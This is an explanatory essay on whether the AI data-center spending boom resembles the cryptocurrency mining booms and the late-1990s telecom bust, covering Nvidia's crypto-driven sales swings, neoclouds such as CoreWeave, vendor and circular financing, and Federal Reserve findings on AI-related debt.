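Doubling the coin's price cuts the payback time by more than half, because the electricity bill does not rise with the price. Miners rush to order machines, but each new machine reduces the income of all the others. A miner who expected to recover the cost of a machine in 125 days instead needs 333, or 2,000 if the coin's price falls back.

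Chip orders depend more on how fast the coin price is rising than on how high it is, so chip sales can collapse even if the coin price never falls. Suppose a quarter of the machines wear out each year, and a boom doubles the number in use from 1 million to 2 million. The manufacturer sells 250,000 replacements in a normal year and 1.25 million machines in the boom year. If the coin price then stays at $10,000, sales fall 60 percent, to 500,000 replacements a year.

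Real miners behave roughly like this. Prat and Walter (2021), in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, accurately predicted the network's computing power from Bitcoin's dollar price. They also found that miners spent a significant share of their rewards on equipment, so a good part of the gains from the boom went to the companies that sold the machines.

Mining capacity adjusts more slowly when prices fall than when they rise. In *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin* (2020), miners withdraw machines once mining loses money, though the model leaves out people who keep mining at a loss because they expect the price to recover. In August 2026, VanEck found that miners' daily revenue was 46 percent lower than a year earlier, but mining difficulty, which tracks computing power, was only 18 percent below its November 2025 peak. Miners, like the owners of old AI chips, keep a machine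 running as long as its revenue covers the electricity it uses. Some of the drop in computing power may have come from miners converting their sites to AI.

This also weakens a common argument that mining costs put a floor under Bitcoin's price. When miners quit, the puzzle gets easier and each coin takes less electricity to produce, so the cost falls along with the price and can't hold it up for long.

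### The shortage of 2017 and the glut of 2018

By 2017 Bitcoin miners were using chips that could do nothing but mine. Nvidia's boom came mainly from ether, the Ethereum network's coin, because GPUs were good at solving the puzzle involved in mining it. Ether rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022).

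Miners bought the same graphics cards as video game players, and shops ran out. Nvidia tried to protect its supply for gamers by launching a separate line of mining chips, but miners kept buying gaming cards as well. Nvidia's gaming revenue rose 52 percent year over year in one quarter of 2017 and 25 percent in the next. Nvidia couldn't track who had bought which card, so its staff could only estimate how much of the growth came from mining.

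The shortage inflated orders further up the supply chain. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that makers of gaming machines over-ordered to be sure of getting enough chips. A manufacturer that expects to receive only half of its order has reason to order twice as much. When miners stopped buying in 2018, there were enough chips to fill the inflated orders, and the cards piled up unsold.

In November 2018 Nvidia forecast revenue of $2.70 billion for the coming quarter, while analysts had expected $3.40 billion. Huang, its chief executive, blamed a "crypto hangover" that had lasted longer than he expected, and the shares fell by as much as 19 percent (Kelleher, 2018, in *Nvidia's Stock Plunges as Much as 19%*). Nvidia planned to sell almost no mid-range gaming chips that quarter so that shops could clear their stock. Huang later told shareholders that it had also delayed new products for the same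 reason (Skinner, 2019, in *Nvidia Cuts Q4 Revenue Forecast by $500 Million, Shares Plunge*).

In January 2019 Nvidia (2019) cut its already lowered forecast to $2.20 billion, and its shares fell another 14 percent, closing at $138.01 (Pressman, 2019, in *Nvidia Shares Just Lost 14%. Wall Street Analysts Try to Explain Why*). They had reached $289.36 in October, a fall of more than half in under four months.

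Cryptocurrency was only part of the cause. Huang also blamed China's slowing economy, and sales to data centers, which had little to do with mining, were below forecast too. In its final results (2019), Nvidia reported that quarterly revenue had fallen 31 percent from the previous quarter, but the rest of the business was big enough to absorb the glut, and revenue for the full year still rose 21 percent.

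The SEC's case was about what Nvidia had told investors during the boom. Analysts repeatedly asked executives how much of the growth in gaming came from mining, to judge whether that growth would last. Nvidia's quarterly reports of August and November 2017 mentioned mining as a factor in another part of the business but not in gaming, which the SEC found misleading. Nvidia acknowledged the effect on gaming in its annual report in February 2018. It settled in May 2022 for $5.5 million, about five hours of its revenue in the year concerned, without admitting or denying the findings.

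### The end of GPU mining on Ethereum

The price of ether rose again in 2020 and 2021, and gamers faced another shortage of graphics cards. Mining was again one cause, along with the surge in demand for computers during the pandemic.

This time Ethereum itself ended mining, replacing it on September 15, 2022 with proof of stake as its way of adding transactions. Owners of ether lock up some of their coins as a guarantee of honest behavior, and the software picks among them to add the next batch of transactions. This takes hardly any computing power, so Ethereum's demand for GPUs disappeared that day, although ether still traded at around $1,500.

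Miners could move their GPUs to smaller coins, but they would earn less. If a coin pays out a tenth as much as Ethereum did and all of Ethereum's miners switch to it, each machine earns about a tenth of its old income at best. Many miners sold their cards instead, and these used cards competed with new ones. Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter to October 2022 was about half what it had been a year earlier, partly because the pandemic boom in computer sales had also ended.

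Ethereum's developers had planned the switch for years but kept postponing it, and miners went on buying GPUs because each delay gave them more time to earn their money back.

### Predictions about Bitcoin

Bitcoin's critics have often been right that it would crash. In December 2013 Mark Williams, who taught finance at Boston University, predicted in Business Insider that it would fall below $10 by the middle of 2014, but it was still above $600 at the end of June. The price eventually fell 85 percent from its peak, reaching a low of about $170 in January 2015.

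Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, called Bitcoin a fraud in September 2017 and said it would not end well. A coin then cost roughly $4,000. The price rose to $19,700 within about three months, then fell to $3,200 a year later. Someone who bet on a fall when Dimon spoke would eventually have been about 20 percent ahead, but would first have faced a loss of nearly four times the original stake. At the low in December 2026, the price was still about ten times what it was when Dimon spoke.

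In his January 2025 interview, when Bitcoin's price was around $100,000, Fama said the probability that it would be worthless within ten years was close to one. The price rose by about a quarter by October and has since fallen to less than half its January 2025 level. His forecast still has eight years left.

Firms that sell cryptocurrency products have not forecast prices much better. In December 2025 the fund manager Grayscale predicted new highs in 2026, partly because the market had not seen the steep final rally that came before earlier crashes (The Block's *Grayscale predicts new bitcoin highs in 2026, dismisses 4-year cycle view*). With less than four weeks of the year left, the price would have to triple to reach a new high. In August 2026 VanEck thought the low might already have come, at $58,500 in June. It expected a milder fall than in earlier cycles, partly because no big cryptocurrency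 company had failed this time. In October thieves took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, and *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (Cabral, 2026) dates the latest downward trend from that breach.

The best of the recent forecasts came from the investment firm Galaxy (2026), which in June predicted a low between $40,000 and $46,000 by the end of the year. The actual low, in December, was $40,907. However, Galaxy also described other scenarios with lows from $30,000 to $62,000, and it used only market data and Bitcoin's transaction records. Three days before the low, the price was still about $14,000 above the top of Galaxy's main range, and it fell that far only because of a scare about encryption.

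## In what ways does the AI compute boom resemble the cryptocurrency booms?

In the cryptocurrency booms, miners bought chips to earn coins, and investors bought coins mostly to resell them. The AI boom also has companies that buy chips and investors who buy those companies' shares. The investors in the two booms are more alike than the chip buyers are, although the most visible links between the booms are companies that moved from mining to AI.

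### From mining to AI

CoreWeave, now one of the best-known neoclouds, began as a cryptocurrency miner. In 2016 its future chief executive, Michael Intrator, and a colleague at a firm that bet on natural gas prices bought a GPU and mined their first block on Ethereum, according to a blog post by Intrator that Runtime quotes. They and a third founder started Atlantic Crypto the next year. *How CoreWeave Went From Crypto Mining to Wall Street's A.I. Bellwether* (2025) recounts that when coin prices collapsed, they renamed the company CoreWeave and raised money to buy as many GPUs as they could from distressed miners, betting that AI developers would eventually need the chips.

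Mining still brought in $9.7 million of CoreWeave's $15.8 million in revenue in 2022, or 61 percent, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025). After Ethereum ended mining, CoreWeave's revenue reached $1.9 billion in 2024, and the company expects at least $13 billion in 2026.

Most Bitcoin miners could not make the same move with their chips, which can only mine. But they could offer AI companies buildings with large grid connections. "The only place where you can get power and size is the miners," one analyst told Fortune (2025). In June 2024, CoreWeave signed a 12-year deal for 200 megawatts at sites owned by Core Scientific, a miner that had gone bankrupt after the 2022 crash. CoreWeave later expanded the deal to about 590 megawatts and $10.2 billion. In July 2025 it offered $9 billion for all of Core Scientific, whose shareholders voted the offer down that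 October.

Other miners followed. Sandmark's *Bitcoin Miners' AI Deals Top $100bn, Filling Void Left by Mining Revenue* (2026) counts more than $114 billion of AI and related computing contracts that miners announced between June 2024 and early July 2026. If those contracts last 12 years on average, they are worth about $9.5 billion a year. At Bitcoin's December 2026 low, new coins issued worldwide were worth less than $7 billion a year. TeraWulf, one of these miners, plans to stop mining by early 2028, when the number of new coins per block is due to halve again, according to Sandmark's *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals*.

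Ansari (2026), writing for S&P Global, links the miners' move into AI hosting with weak Bitcoin prices. The move is good evidence that hosting AI tenants pays better than mining, but not that the tenants will keep paying for 12 years. It also ties the miners' shares to the AI boom. When Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, shares of IREN, a Bitcoin miner that now rents out AI chips, fell about 8 percent along with those of other neoclouds.

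Cryptocurrency money also went directly into an AI developer. The exchange FTX and its sister trading firm put about $500 million into Anthropic before FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of stealing customers' deposits. In 2024 the managers of the bankruptcy sold the stake for about $1.3 billion, more than twice its cost, and the money went toward repaying those customers.

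### Where the buyer's return comes from

A miner earns newly issued coins, which are worth only what somebody else will pay for them. A company that rents out AI chips earns money from customers who want the computing, and Anthropic's $17 billion of quarterly revenue is evidence that many customers will pay for the results. But some AI developers still lose money, so part of the rent they pay comes from investors who hope for profits later. If those investors lost hope, that part of the rent would stop, as a miner's income does when nobody will buy the coins.

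For people who buy shares the contrast is weaker than it looks. Take the share from the earlier example, which pays $1 next year, grows its payments by 6 percent a year and is worth $50 to an investor who requires 8 percent. The part of its value that comes from the first n years of payments is

1 − ((1 + g)/(1 + r))ⁿ

If a company's payouts to shareholders grow 6 percent a year indefinitely and investors discount them at 8 percent, the first five years of payouts make up about 9 percent of the stock's present value. An investor who plans to sell after five years depends on the next buyer for the other 91 percent, much as a Bitcoin holder depends on the next buyer for the coin's entire value.

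A share that pays $1 a year yields 2 percent at $50. If panic pushes the price to $10 and the payment holds, the yield rises to 10 percent, which will attract buyers who don't intend to resell and so support the price. Bitcoin makes no payments, so it has no such buyers. But anyone who bought the share at $50 would still have lost 80 percent by then.

### How quickly a price fall cuts chip orders

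A fall in a coin's price cuts miners' income the same day. A fall in AI shares does not directly reduce a data center's income, and it affects chip orders mainly by making it harder to raise money.

A moderate rise in the cost of money does little harm. Under the level-payment formula from the break-even calculation, $60 billion of chips that last four years must earn $18.9 billion a year to give investors a 10 percent return, and $20.6 billion, only 9 percent more, to give them 14 percent.

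In the autumn of 2026, AI shares fell sharply, yet Nvidia forecast another record quarter. In mid-November, CoreWeave's shares were down about 22 percent over the year, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Tumbles as Jensen Huang Exit Rattles Nvidia-Backed Neoclouds* (2026). But the company had just raised its revenue forecast and still planned to spend $37–39 billion on chips and buildings during 2026. Its customers had signed contracts for $132.5 billion of future business, about nine years of revenue at its current rate. Cryptocurrency miners had no comparable contracts and could stop ordering chips at any time.

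Lenders may stop lending altogether instead of charging a little more. CoreWeave plans to spend nearly three times its revenue this year, so if it could not raise money, it would have to cut orders within months, regardless of its customer contracts. Nvidia also depends far more on AI than it ever did on cryptocurrency mining. In 2018 the rest of its business could absorb the loss of sales to miners, but data centers now account for 93 percent of its revenue.

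### Rising prices that pay for more buying

Part of the demand for Bitcoin comes from its own rising price. Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, a listed company, sells shares and bonds to buy Bitcoin. Sandmark's *Bank of Korea Names Strategy, Stablecoin Issuers in Rare Contagion Warning* reports that the company made about 70 percent of the year's purchases, by one research firm's count.

Suppose such a company has 100 shares and 100 coins worth $50,000 each, and enthusiasm has pushed its share price to $100,000, twice the value of the coins behind it. It sells 10 new shares for $1 million and buys 20 coins. Each share now has 1.09 coins behind it instead of one, so existing shareholders are better off, and the purchase helps push up the coin's price. If the share price had fallen to $40,000 before the sale, the same 10 shares would have bought only 8 coins and left each share with 0.98 of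 a coin. At that price the company has no reason to keep buying, and if it owes money it may have to sell coins into a falling market.

AI has a weaker version of this loop. High share prices and easy credit help companies buy chips, the orders raise Nvidia's profits, and Nvidia invests some of the profits in its customers. Nvidia owns about 12 percent of CoreWeave, in which it invested another $2 billion in January 2026. The telecom boom also involved very similar circular financing.

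Most of the spending does not depend on the loop. According to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026), Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta pay for data centers out of operating cash, while neoclouds have to use other people's money. This is less true than it was a year ago, because three of the four spent more than they generated in the third quarter. Meta has announced a new class of shares to raise money for AI, and its share price fell 7 percent after that news and a mixed quarterly report, according to Daodu (2026), in *Bitcoin Analysis*. If the largest buyers come to rely on selling shares, AI spending will respond to share prices more like Strategy's bitcoin purchases do.

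### Who has borrowed

Traders do much of the borrowing in cryptocurrency. Most trading takes place in perpetual futures, contracts that let people bet on the price with borrowed money, and S&P Global finds that this makes Bitcoin more volatile than other assets. A trader who puts up $1,000 to control $10,000 of Bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls 10 percent, and the exchange's software automatically sells the position at around that point. Those sales push the price down further, which triggers automatic sales of other traders' positions.

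In AI, the companies that build data centers do much of the borrowing. By the end of 2024, CoreWeave had raised $12.9 billion in loans backed by its assets, according to Fortune (2025). In the third quarter of 2026 it paid $846 million in net interest, 23 percent of its revenue, and lost $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). It has also begun to rely on advance payments from customers, which came to $2.1 billion that quarter, more than its operations brought in. In November it ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being, according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026), which also quotes an analyst calling the company "a structurally challenged business".

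A price fall can wipe out a trader in minutes, but a data center's owner usually has until the next loan falls due or a large customer stops paying. Trouble from AI borrowing would therefore probably build up over quarters and hurt lenders and suppliers as well as the people who made the bet.

### How supply responds, and what is left afterward

Adding mining machines only divides a fixed number of coins among more machines, whereas adding AI chips supplies more computing. What each chip then earns depends on how much more computing customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is a constant e, doubling capacity multiplies the rent each chip earns by 2^(−1/e).

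| Elasticity of demand | Rent per chip after capacity doubles (100 before) | Total rent (100 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 71 | 141 |

Mining resembles the middle row of the table. AI companies are betting on something like the bottom row, along with new uses that increase demand at any price. If they are wrong and customers need only a limited amount of computing, chip owners could end up worse off than miners.

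Scarcity also works differently, because the cap on Bitcoin's supply is permanent, while a shortage of chips or electricity ends when factories and power plants catch up. During the shortage, AI companies have the same reason to over-order that makers of gaming machines had in 2017, and nobody can measure how much of the current demand comes from over-ordering until the shortage ends.

Gamers bought many used mining GPUs, and CoreWeave bought others for AI. Today's data center chips are less likely to be resold for a different purpose, because most have no monitor output and AI is already their biggest use. If demand fell, they would keep running AI at lower rents. Buildings and grid connections last longer and can be used for other things, as the miners' deals show, which is a reason to expect the sites to keep more of their value than the chips.

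### Do Bitcoin and AI shares move together?

Bitcoin and technology stocks often move together, although the link is neither stable nor specific to AI. In October 2026 Daodu reported a 21-day correlation of 0.67 between Bitcoin and the Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, but a 63-day correlation of only 0.38. A correlation of 1 means that two prices always move in step, and 0 means no relationship. Even at 0.67, only about 45 percent (0.67 squared) of the variation in one price goes along with variation in the other.

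Gibson (2026) reports in *Bitcoin back on Nasdaq leash as AI stocks call the shots* that the Nasdaq Composite and Bitcoin both fell 5.5 percent on November 5, while gold rose slightly. Nigel Green, who runs the financial advisory firm deVere, told her that Bitcoin now sits in the same portfolios as the big AI shares, so funds that need to cut risk quickly sell both. Che, Copestake and colleagues (2023) support his point about ownership in *The Crypto Cycle and US Monetary Policy*, which found that crypto became more correlated with shares at about the time large institutions started buying it.

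Green also expected Bitcoin to rise when AI shares did. *Wall Street Bounces, Bitcoin Doesn't* (2026) reports that within days, Bitcoin failed to join a rebound on Wall Street. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls as Much as 13.5% as Cybersecurity and Chip Shares Rise* (2026) reports that on December 3, the day of the encryption scare, the Nasdaq-100 gained 0.89 percent while Bitcoin plunged. If the scare caused that week's losses, progress in AI hurt Bitcoin, though EconoTimes cautions that the timing alone does not prove it did.

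Drexler, Guettler and Sun (2026) ran the most careful test in *Crypto Is Coming of Age*, using price data from April 2013 to March 2026. They estimated Bitcoin's beta, the percentage it tends to move when a share index moves 1 percent. Against the Dow Jones index of thirty large American companies, beta was about zero until December 2020 and about 1.3 afterward. Against the Nasdaq, it rose from zero to about 0.4. In a regression with both indexes, the Nasdaq added nothing measurable, and they concluded that Bitcoin follows general market sentiment more than the fortunes of technology companies.

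The Nasdaq and the Dow overlap, so the paper checked whether the result depended on which index their shared movements were attributed to. When they were attributed to the Nasdaq, the Dow's own movements still had a beta of 0.79 after 2020, but when they were attributed to the Dow, the Nasdaq's own movements had a beta of only 0.11. The check is convincing for the period it covers, but the data end before the autumn sell-off, and the Dow has included Nvidia since late 2024.

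*Bitcoin Comovement With AI Equities Beyond Equity Risk Sentiment* (Adebayo and Kirikkaleli, 2026) compares Bitcoin with AI shares from January 2019 to June 2025. It finds a weak link from day to day and a mostly positive one over long horizons, which remains after allowing for measures of market fear. Both assets rose enormously in this period, which makes a long-run link easy to find, so the link is weak evidence that one drives the other.

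Bitcoin also peaked well before AI shares. It reached its record in October 2025 and had lost about a third of its value by the time AI shares began to fall sharply. Anyone who had treated Bitcoin's peak as an early warning would have waited about a year for that fall.

### Which similarities bear on whether prices will fall?

There is a reasonable case for the comparison. In both booms, buyers responded to claims about a world-changing technology that they could not verify, and a chip shortage made demand look permanent. Some of the same funds and companies took part in both, and Nvidia sold to customers whose future income nobody could forecast. The 2018 crypto downturn gives investors reason to distrust an apparently full order book.

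The argument against the comparison is that, unlike cryptocurrency mining, AI has paying users and its largest chip buyers are profitable companies with other businesses.

| Feature | Cryptocurrency booms | AI compute boom | Bearing on a price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip buyer's income | New coins, sold to other buyers | Mostly payments for use | Strong, and favors AI |
| Share or coin buyer's return | Resale | Mostly resale over a few years | Strong |
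| Effect of falling prices on chip orders | Direct, within months | Indirect, through funding | Strong for neoclouds, weaker for the largest buyers |
| Borrowing | Mostly traders | Mostly builders | Strong, but slower in AI |
| New capacity | Splits a fixed income | May lower or raise total income | Strong |
| Second use for chips | Gaming and AI, for GPUs | More AI, at lower rents | Matters more to lenders than to shareholders |
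| Shared companies, sites and chips | Miners and Nvidia | Neoclouds and Nvidia | Slight |
| Daily price movements | Follow the wider market | Follow the wider market | Slight |

CoreWeave's origins and FTX's stake are poor evidence about prices. A company that once mined Ethereum can own data centers that customers need, and two assets can fall on the same day because the same fund sold both. The reliance on outside money matters much more, and it is concentrated in the neoclouds and some AI developers. Shareholders' reliance on reselling their shares also matters, and it extends across the whole chain, including Nvidia.

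Real revenue makes a collapse to nothing unlikely, but it does not show that today's price is right. Suppose a company earns $2 a share and its shares sell for $100, or 50 times earnings. Over five years its earnings double to $4 a share, but investors now expect slower growth and pay only 20 times earnings. The shares then sell for $80, so shareholders have lost a fifth of their money even though profit doubled.

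CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was 168 percent higher than a year earlier, while its shares were about 22 percent lower.

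## Is the telecom boom of the late 1990s a closer match?

The telecom boom is a closer match in most ways. Telecom companies in the late 1990s borrowed heavily to build networks that people paid to use, and their suppliers lent them part of the money. The technology worked, and the internet became as important as its promoters had promised, but many of the people who financed the networks lost most of their money. The biggest difference is who is spending. Many of the telecom builders had never made a profit, while the largest AI builders own some of the most profitable businesses in the world.

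### The false claim about internet traffic

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American phone markets to new competitors just as households were starting to go online. Investors funded dozens of new carriers, and many of them laid fiber-optic cable, which carries data as light through strands of glass. Publicly traded telecom service companies raised their annual capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. The industry's revenue grew far more slowly, from roughly $210 billion in 1996 to $300 billion in 2001, or about 7 percent a year.

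An estimate that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days persuaded many builders that the revenue would follow. It came from UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by the phone company WorldCom, and the US Commerce Department published it in April 1998. Doubling every 100 days would have multiplied traffic by about 12.6 (2^(365/100)) every year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, put actual growth at about 100 percent a year, or a factor of 2.

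| December | Estimated traffic on US backbones, terabytes a month | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

By the end of 2000 the claim implied more than a thousand times the traffic that existed.

The Commerce Department's figure had once been roughly true. Traffic grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, doubling every 110 days, and then growth slowed. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the figure through a software company's white paper to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. Three days later Odlyzko added that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about capacity, and only on their own network. Other people turned this into a figure for all internet traffic.

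The demand figures for AI are more reliable than those from the telecom boom. According to a securities filing, Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which happens to be a doubling about every 100 days. But even an accurate growth rate misleads people who extend it too far. In its latest quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly, at a pace that would double it in about 164 days.

Carriers failed even though traffic was doubling every year, partly because they all built the same routes. Charles Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, quotes a consultant who remembered each company in Washington laying fiber next to what another had put down the month before, until the mayor imposed a moratorium on trenching. Equipment makers had also learned to send many colors of light down one strand. By 2001 the best systems on sale could carry more than a hundred times as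 much data per strand as a typical line had in the mid-1990s. In 2002 carriers were using only 2.7 percent of their fiber.

### Lucent, Nortel and Cisco

Lucent and Nortel sold much of the equipment for fiber networks. Both lent money to customers who could not easily borrow elsewhere, a practice called vendor financing. The supplier lends a new carrier the price of the equipment, and sometimes more, to spend on the supplier's products. It reports the sale at once but learns only years later whether the customer can pay. By late 2000 Lucent had committed about $8 billion in loans and guarantees to customers, and Nortel about $3 billion.

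Winstar, a carrier that connected office buildings by radio, was one of Lucent's biggest borrowers. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion. When Lucent refused a further loan in April 2001, Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks. A court later found that Lucent had pushed Winstar into buying equipment well before it needed any. Carriers also used questionable deals with each other to increase the revenue they reported. Qwest and Global Crossing, for example, swapped capacity on their networks.

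When investors stopped buying telecom shares and bonds in 2000 and 2001, carriers that needed new money to pay old debts began to default. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom filed that July, after admitting to a huge accounting fraud. Caslon, an Australian consultancy, reports that the regional carrier McLeodUSA, once worth more than $5 billion, went through bankruptcy in 2002 and again in 2005. Blogcritics quotes an estimate from The New Republic that telecom companies lost about $2 trillion of their $3 trillion peak value.

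| | Peak | Low in 2002 | Fall | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | $80.06, March 2000 | $8.60 | 89 percent | Regained its peak in December 2025 |
| Lucent | About $84, December 1999 | Under $1 | 99 percent | Merged with Alcatel in 2006 |
| Nortel | C$124.50, July 2000 | Under C$1 | 99 percent | Bankrupt in 2009 |
| Nasdaq Composite | 5,049, March 2000 | 1,114 | 78 percent | Regained its peak in April 2015 |

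Lucent's figure exaggerates the loss a little, because its shareholders also received shares in businesses that it spun off.

People most often compare Nvidia with Cisco, which made the routers that direct internet traffic. Cisco was profitable, dominant and briefly the most valuable company in the world. In early 2001 its revenue dropped 30 percent in a single quarter, and it wrote off $2.2 billion of components and products it had lined up for orders that never came. Cisco survived, and its yearly earnings rose about sevenfold, from 36 cents a share in 2000 to $2.55 in 2025. But someone who bought at the peak of about $80 had paid more than 200 times earnings, and when the price returned to that level, investors were paying about 31 times. The fall in that ratio cancelled out 25 years of earnings growth. Consumer prices nearly doubled over the same period, so a shareholder who held on throughout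 was still down by almost half in real terms, before counting the dividends that Cisco started paying in 2011.

### Spending as a share of the economy

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) projects that American AI construction will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. The paper's March draft includes the averages for earlier booms.

| Boom | Years | Average share of US GDP |
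|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4 percent |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1 percent |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6 percent |
| Telecom and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8 percent |
| AI, projected | 2025–2032 | 3.6 percent |

The projection starts with the cost of a data center that draws one gigawatt of power, about $41 billion. Developers' plans imply 183 gigawatts of new capacity by 2032, at a cost of about $7.5 trillion. Spending on projects that finish after 2032 brings the total to $10.3 trillion. The estimate was 2.8 percent in the March draft and rose by almost a third in six months. It also depends on developers building what they have announced, and telecom carriers had also announced large plans in 1999. But if developers built only half, the share would still be 1.8 percent, more than twice the telecom average.

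Current spending allows a less speculative comparison. Telecom companies spent $121 billion in 2000, about 1.2 percent of GDP. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend about 2.3 percent of GDP in 2026, though some of that will go to data centers abroad and to Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI avoids this problem by counting only investment inside the United States, and for computers only the spending above the earlier trend. The hyperscalers' spending will also have grown faster, almost fivefold in three years, compared with 2.6-fold in five years for telecom. The Federal Reserve thinks the pace of investment may soon pass that of the 1990s telecom cycle, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of the Fed's latest financial stability report.

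Comparing investment booms by their share of GDP ignores how long the assets last. A railroad could still be useful if traffic took twenty years to arrive. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment that has to recover its cost in perhaps six years, so AI companies that overbuild have less time for demand to catch up.

### How circular financing works

Suppose a chip maker buys $2 billion of new shares in a neocloud. Lenders add $8 billion, secured by the chips the neocloud will buy, because the chip maker guarantees that those chips will fetch at least $4 billion in two years. The neocloud spends all $10 billion on the chips, which cost the chip maker $2.5 billion to supply. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue, although a fifth of it was its own money and lenders might have withheld some of the rest without the guarantee.

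Two years later the neocloud loses its main customer and defaults, still owing $6 billion. The lenders seize the chips and sell them for $2.5 billion. The chip maker pays the lenders $1.5 billion under its guarantee, and its shares in the neocloud become worthless. The lenders lose the remaining $2 billion. By comparison, a telecom supplier that lent its customer the full price of equipment costing $5.5 billion to make, and recovered $2 billion from repayments and resale, would have lost $3.5 billion.

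| Billions of dollars | Chip maker | Telecom supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the equipment sold | +10 | +10 |
| Cost of making it | −2.5 | −5.5 |
| Money invested in or lent to the customer | −2 | −10 |
| Paid under the guarantee | −1.5 | 0 |
| Recovered | 0 | +2 |
| **Result** | **+4** | **−3.5** |

The chip maker comes out $4 billion ahead on a customer that went bankrupt. Its profit margin is so wide that it can afford to support weak buyers, which Lucent could not. The larger damage comes afterward, when the chip maker gets no repeat of the $10 billion order and the seized chips compete with new ones. If investors had valued the chip maker at 25 times its yearly profit, the $7.5 billion of gross profit from that order could have accounted for almost $190 billion of its market value.

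Supplier finance is common in other industries. Carmakers lend to car buyers, for example, and the arrangement is sound as long as the buyers have income from another source. The worry about AI is that too much of the neoclouds' and developers' income may depend on supplier finance.

A commentary in Capital Ethiopia (2026) argues that Nvidia's support lets thinly capitalized neoclouds raise private money on attractive terms. In July 2026 Nvidia was discussing a $250 billion guarantee for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI plans to use, along with $350 billion of chip financing, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*. The guarantee it signed in August is capped at $105 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, stresses that Nvidia is backing the value of the data centers and has not promised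 to pay OpenAI's rent, which limits what Nvidia could owe. Nvidia pays only if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay and does not correct it, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*. The cover builds up as leases start and then shrinks over 20 years.

By October 25 Nvidia had paid nothing under any guarantee, and its maximum exposure was $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That maximum is about a quarter of Nvidia's annual revenue at the current rate, close to the ratio Lucent reached in 2000. But Nvidia earns that much operating profit in less than five months, whereas Lucent's commitments were several times its profit for the year. Still, if the guarantees came due, Nvidia's own sales would probably be falling. Nvidia has also committed $279 billion to suppliers for parts and manufacturing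 capacity, the kind of commitment that led to Cisco's write-off in 2001.

### What the Federal Reserve found

The Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 13, 2026 was its first to include a section on borrowing for data centers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31 percent of the investment-grade bonds (those rating agencies consider unlikely to default) that companies outside finance issued this year, up from less than 6 percent. The Fed puts public debt outstanding for advanced computing above $1.1 trillion and says private loans make the full total hard to measure.

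Seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) also have more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets, compared with about $800 billion of reported debt. More than $1 trillion of the commitments is rent on leases that have not started. The other $2 trillion or more is made up of guarantees, and of contracts that require a company to pay for supplies whether or not it takes them.

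The total is less alarming when broken down. Cape Fear Advisors, a research newsletter, rebuilt it from company filings and reached $3.18 trillion, of which only $115 billion, or about 4 percent, was guarantees for other companies. Adding Nvidia's later Ohio deal raises that share to 7 percent. Most of the rest is the companies' own future rent and orders, which they would have to pay anyway if their business grows as planned. The Fed also counted payments due over many years at face value. At a 6 percent discount rate, $1.14 trillion of rent owed in equal payments over 15 years has a present value of about $740 billion.

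But small guarantees can support large loans. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of chips so that smaller AI companies can borrow to buy them. The Fed warned that big technology companies could therefore absorb losses from weaker ones, and that their true exposure may be much larger than it appears on their balance sheets.

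Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta used a guarantee of this type for Hyperion, its data center in Louisiana. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, about 90 percent of the project's value. Meta agreed to rent the campus from 2029 to 2049, but under four-year leases that it can decline to renew. If Meta leaves, the owners sell the property and Meta covers any shortfall below an agreed minimum price. Lenders get nearly the security of a 20-year lease, and Meta reports neither the future rent nor the guarantee as a liability.

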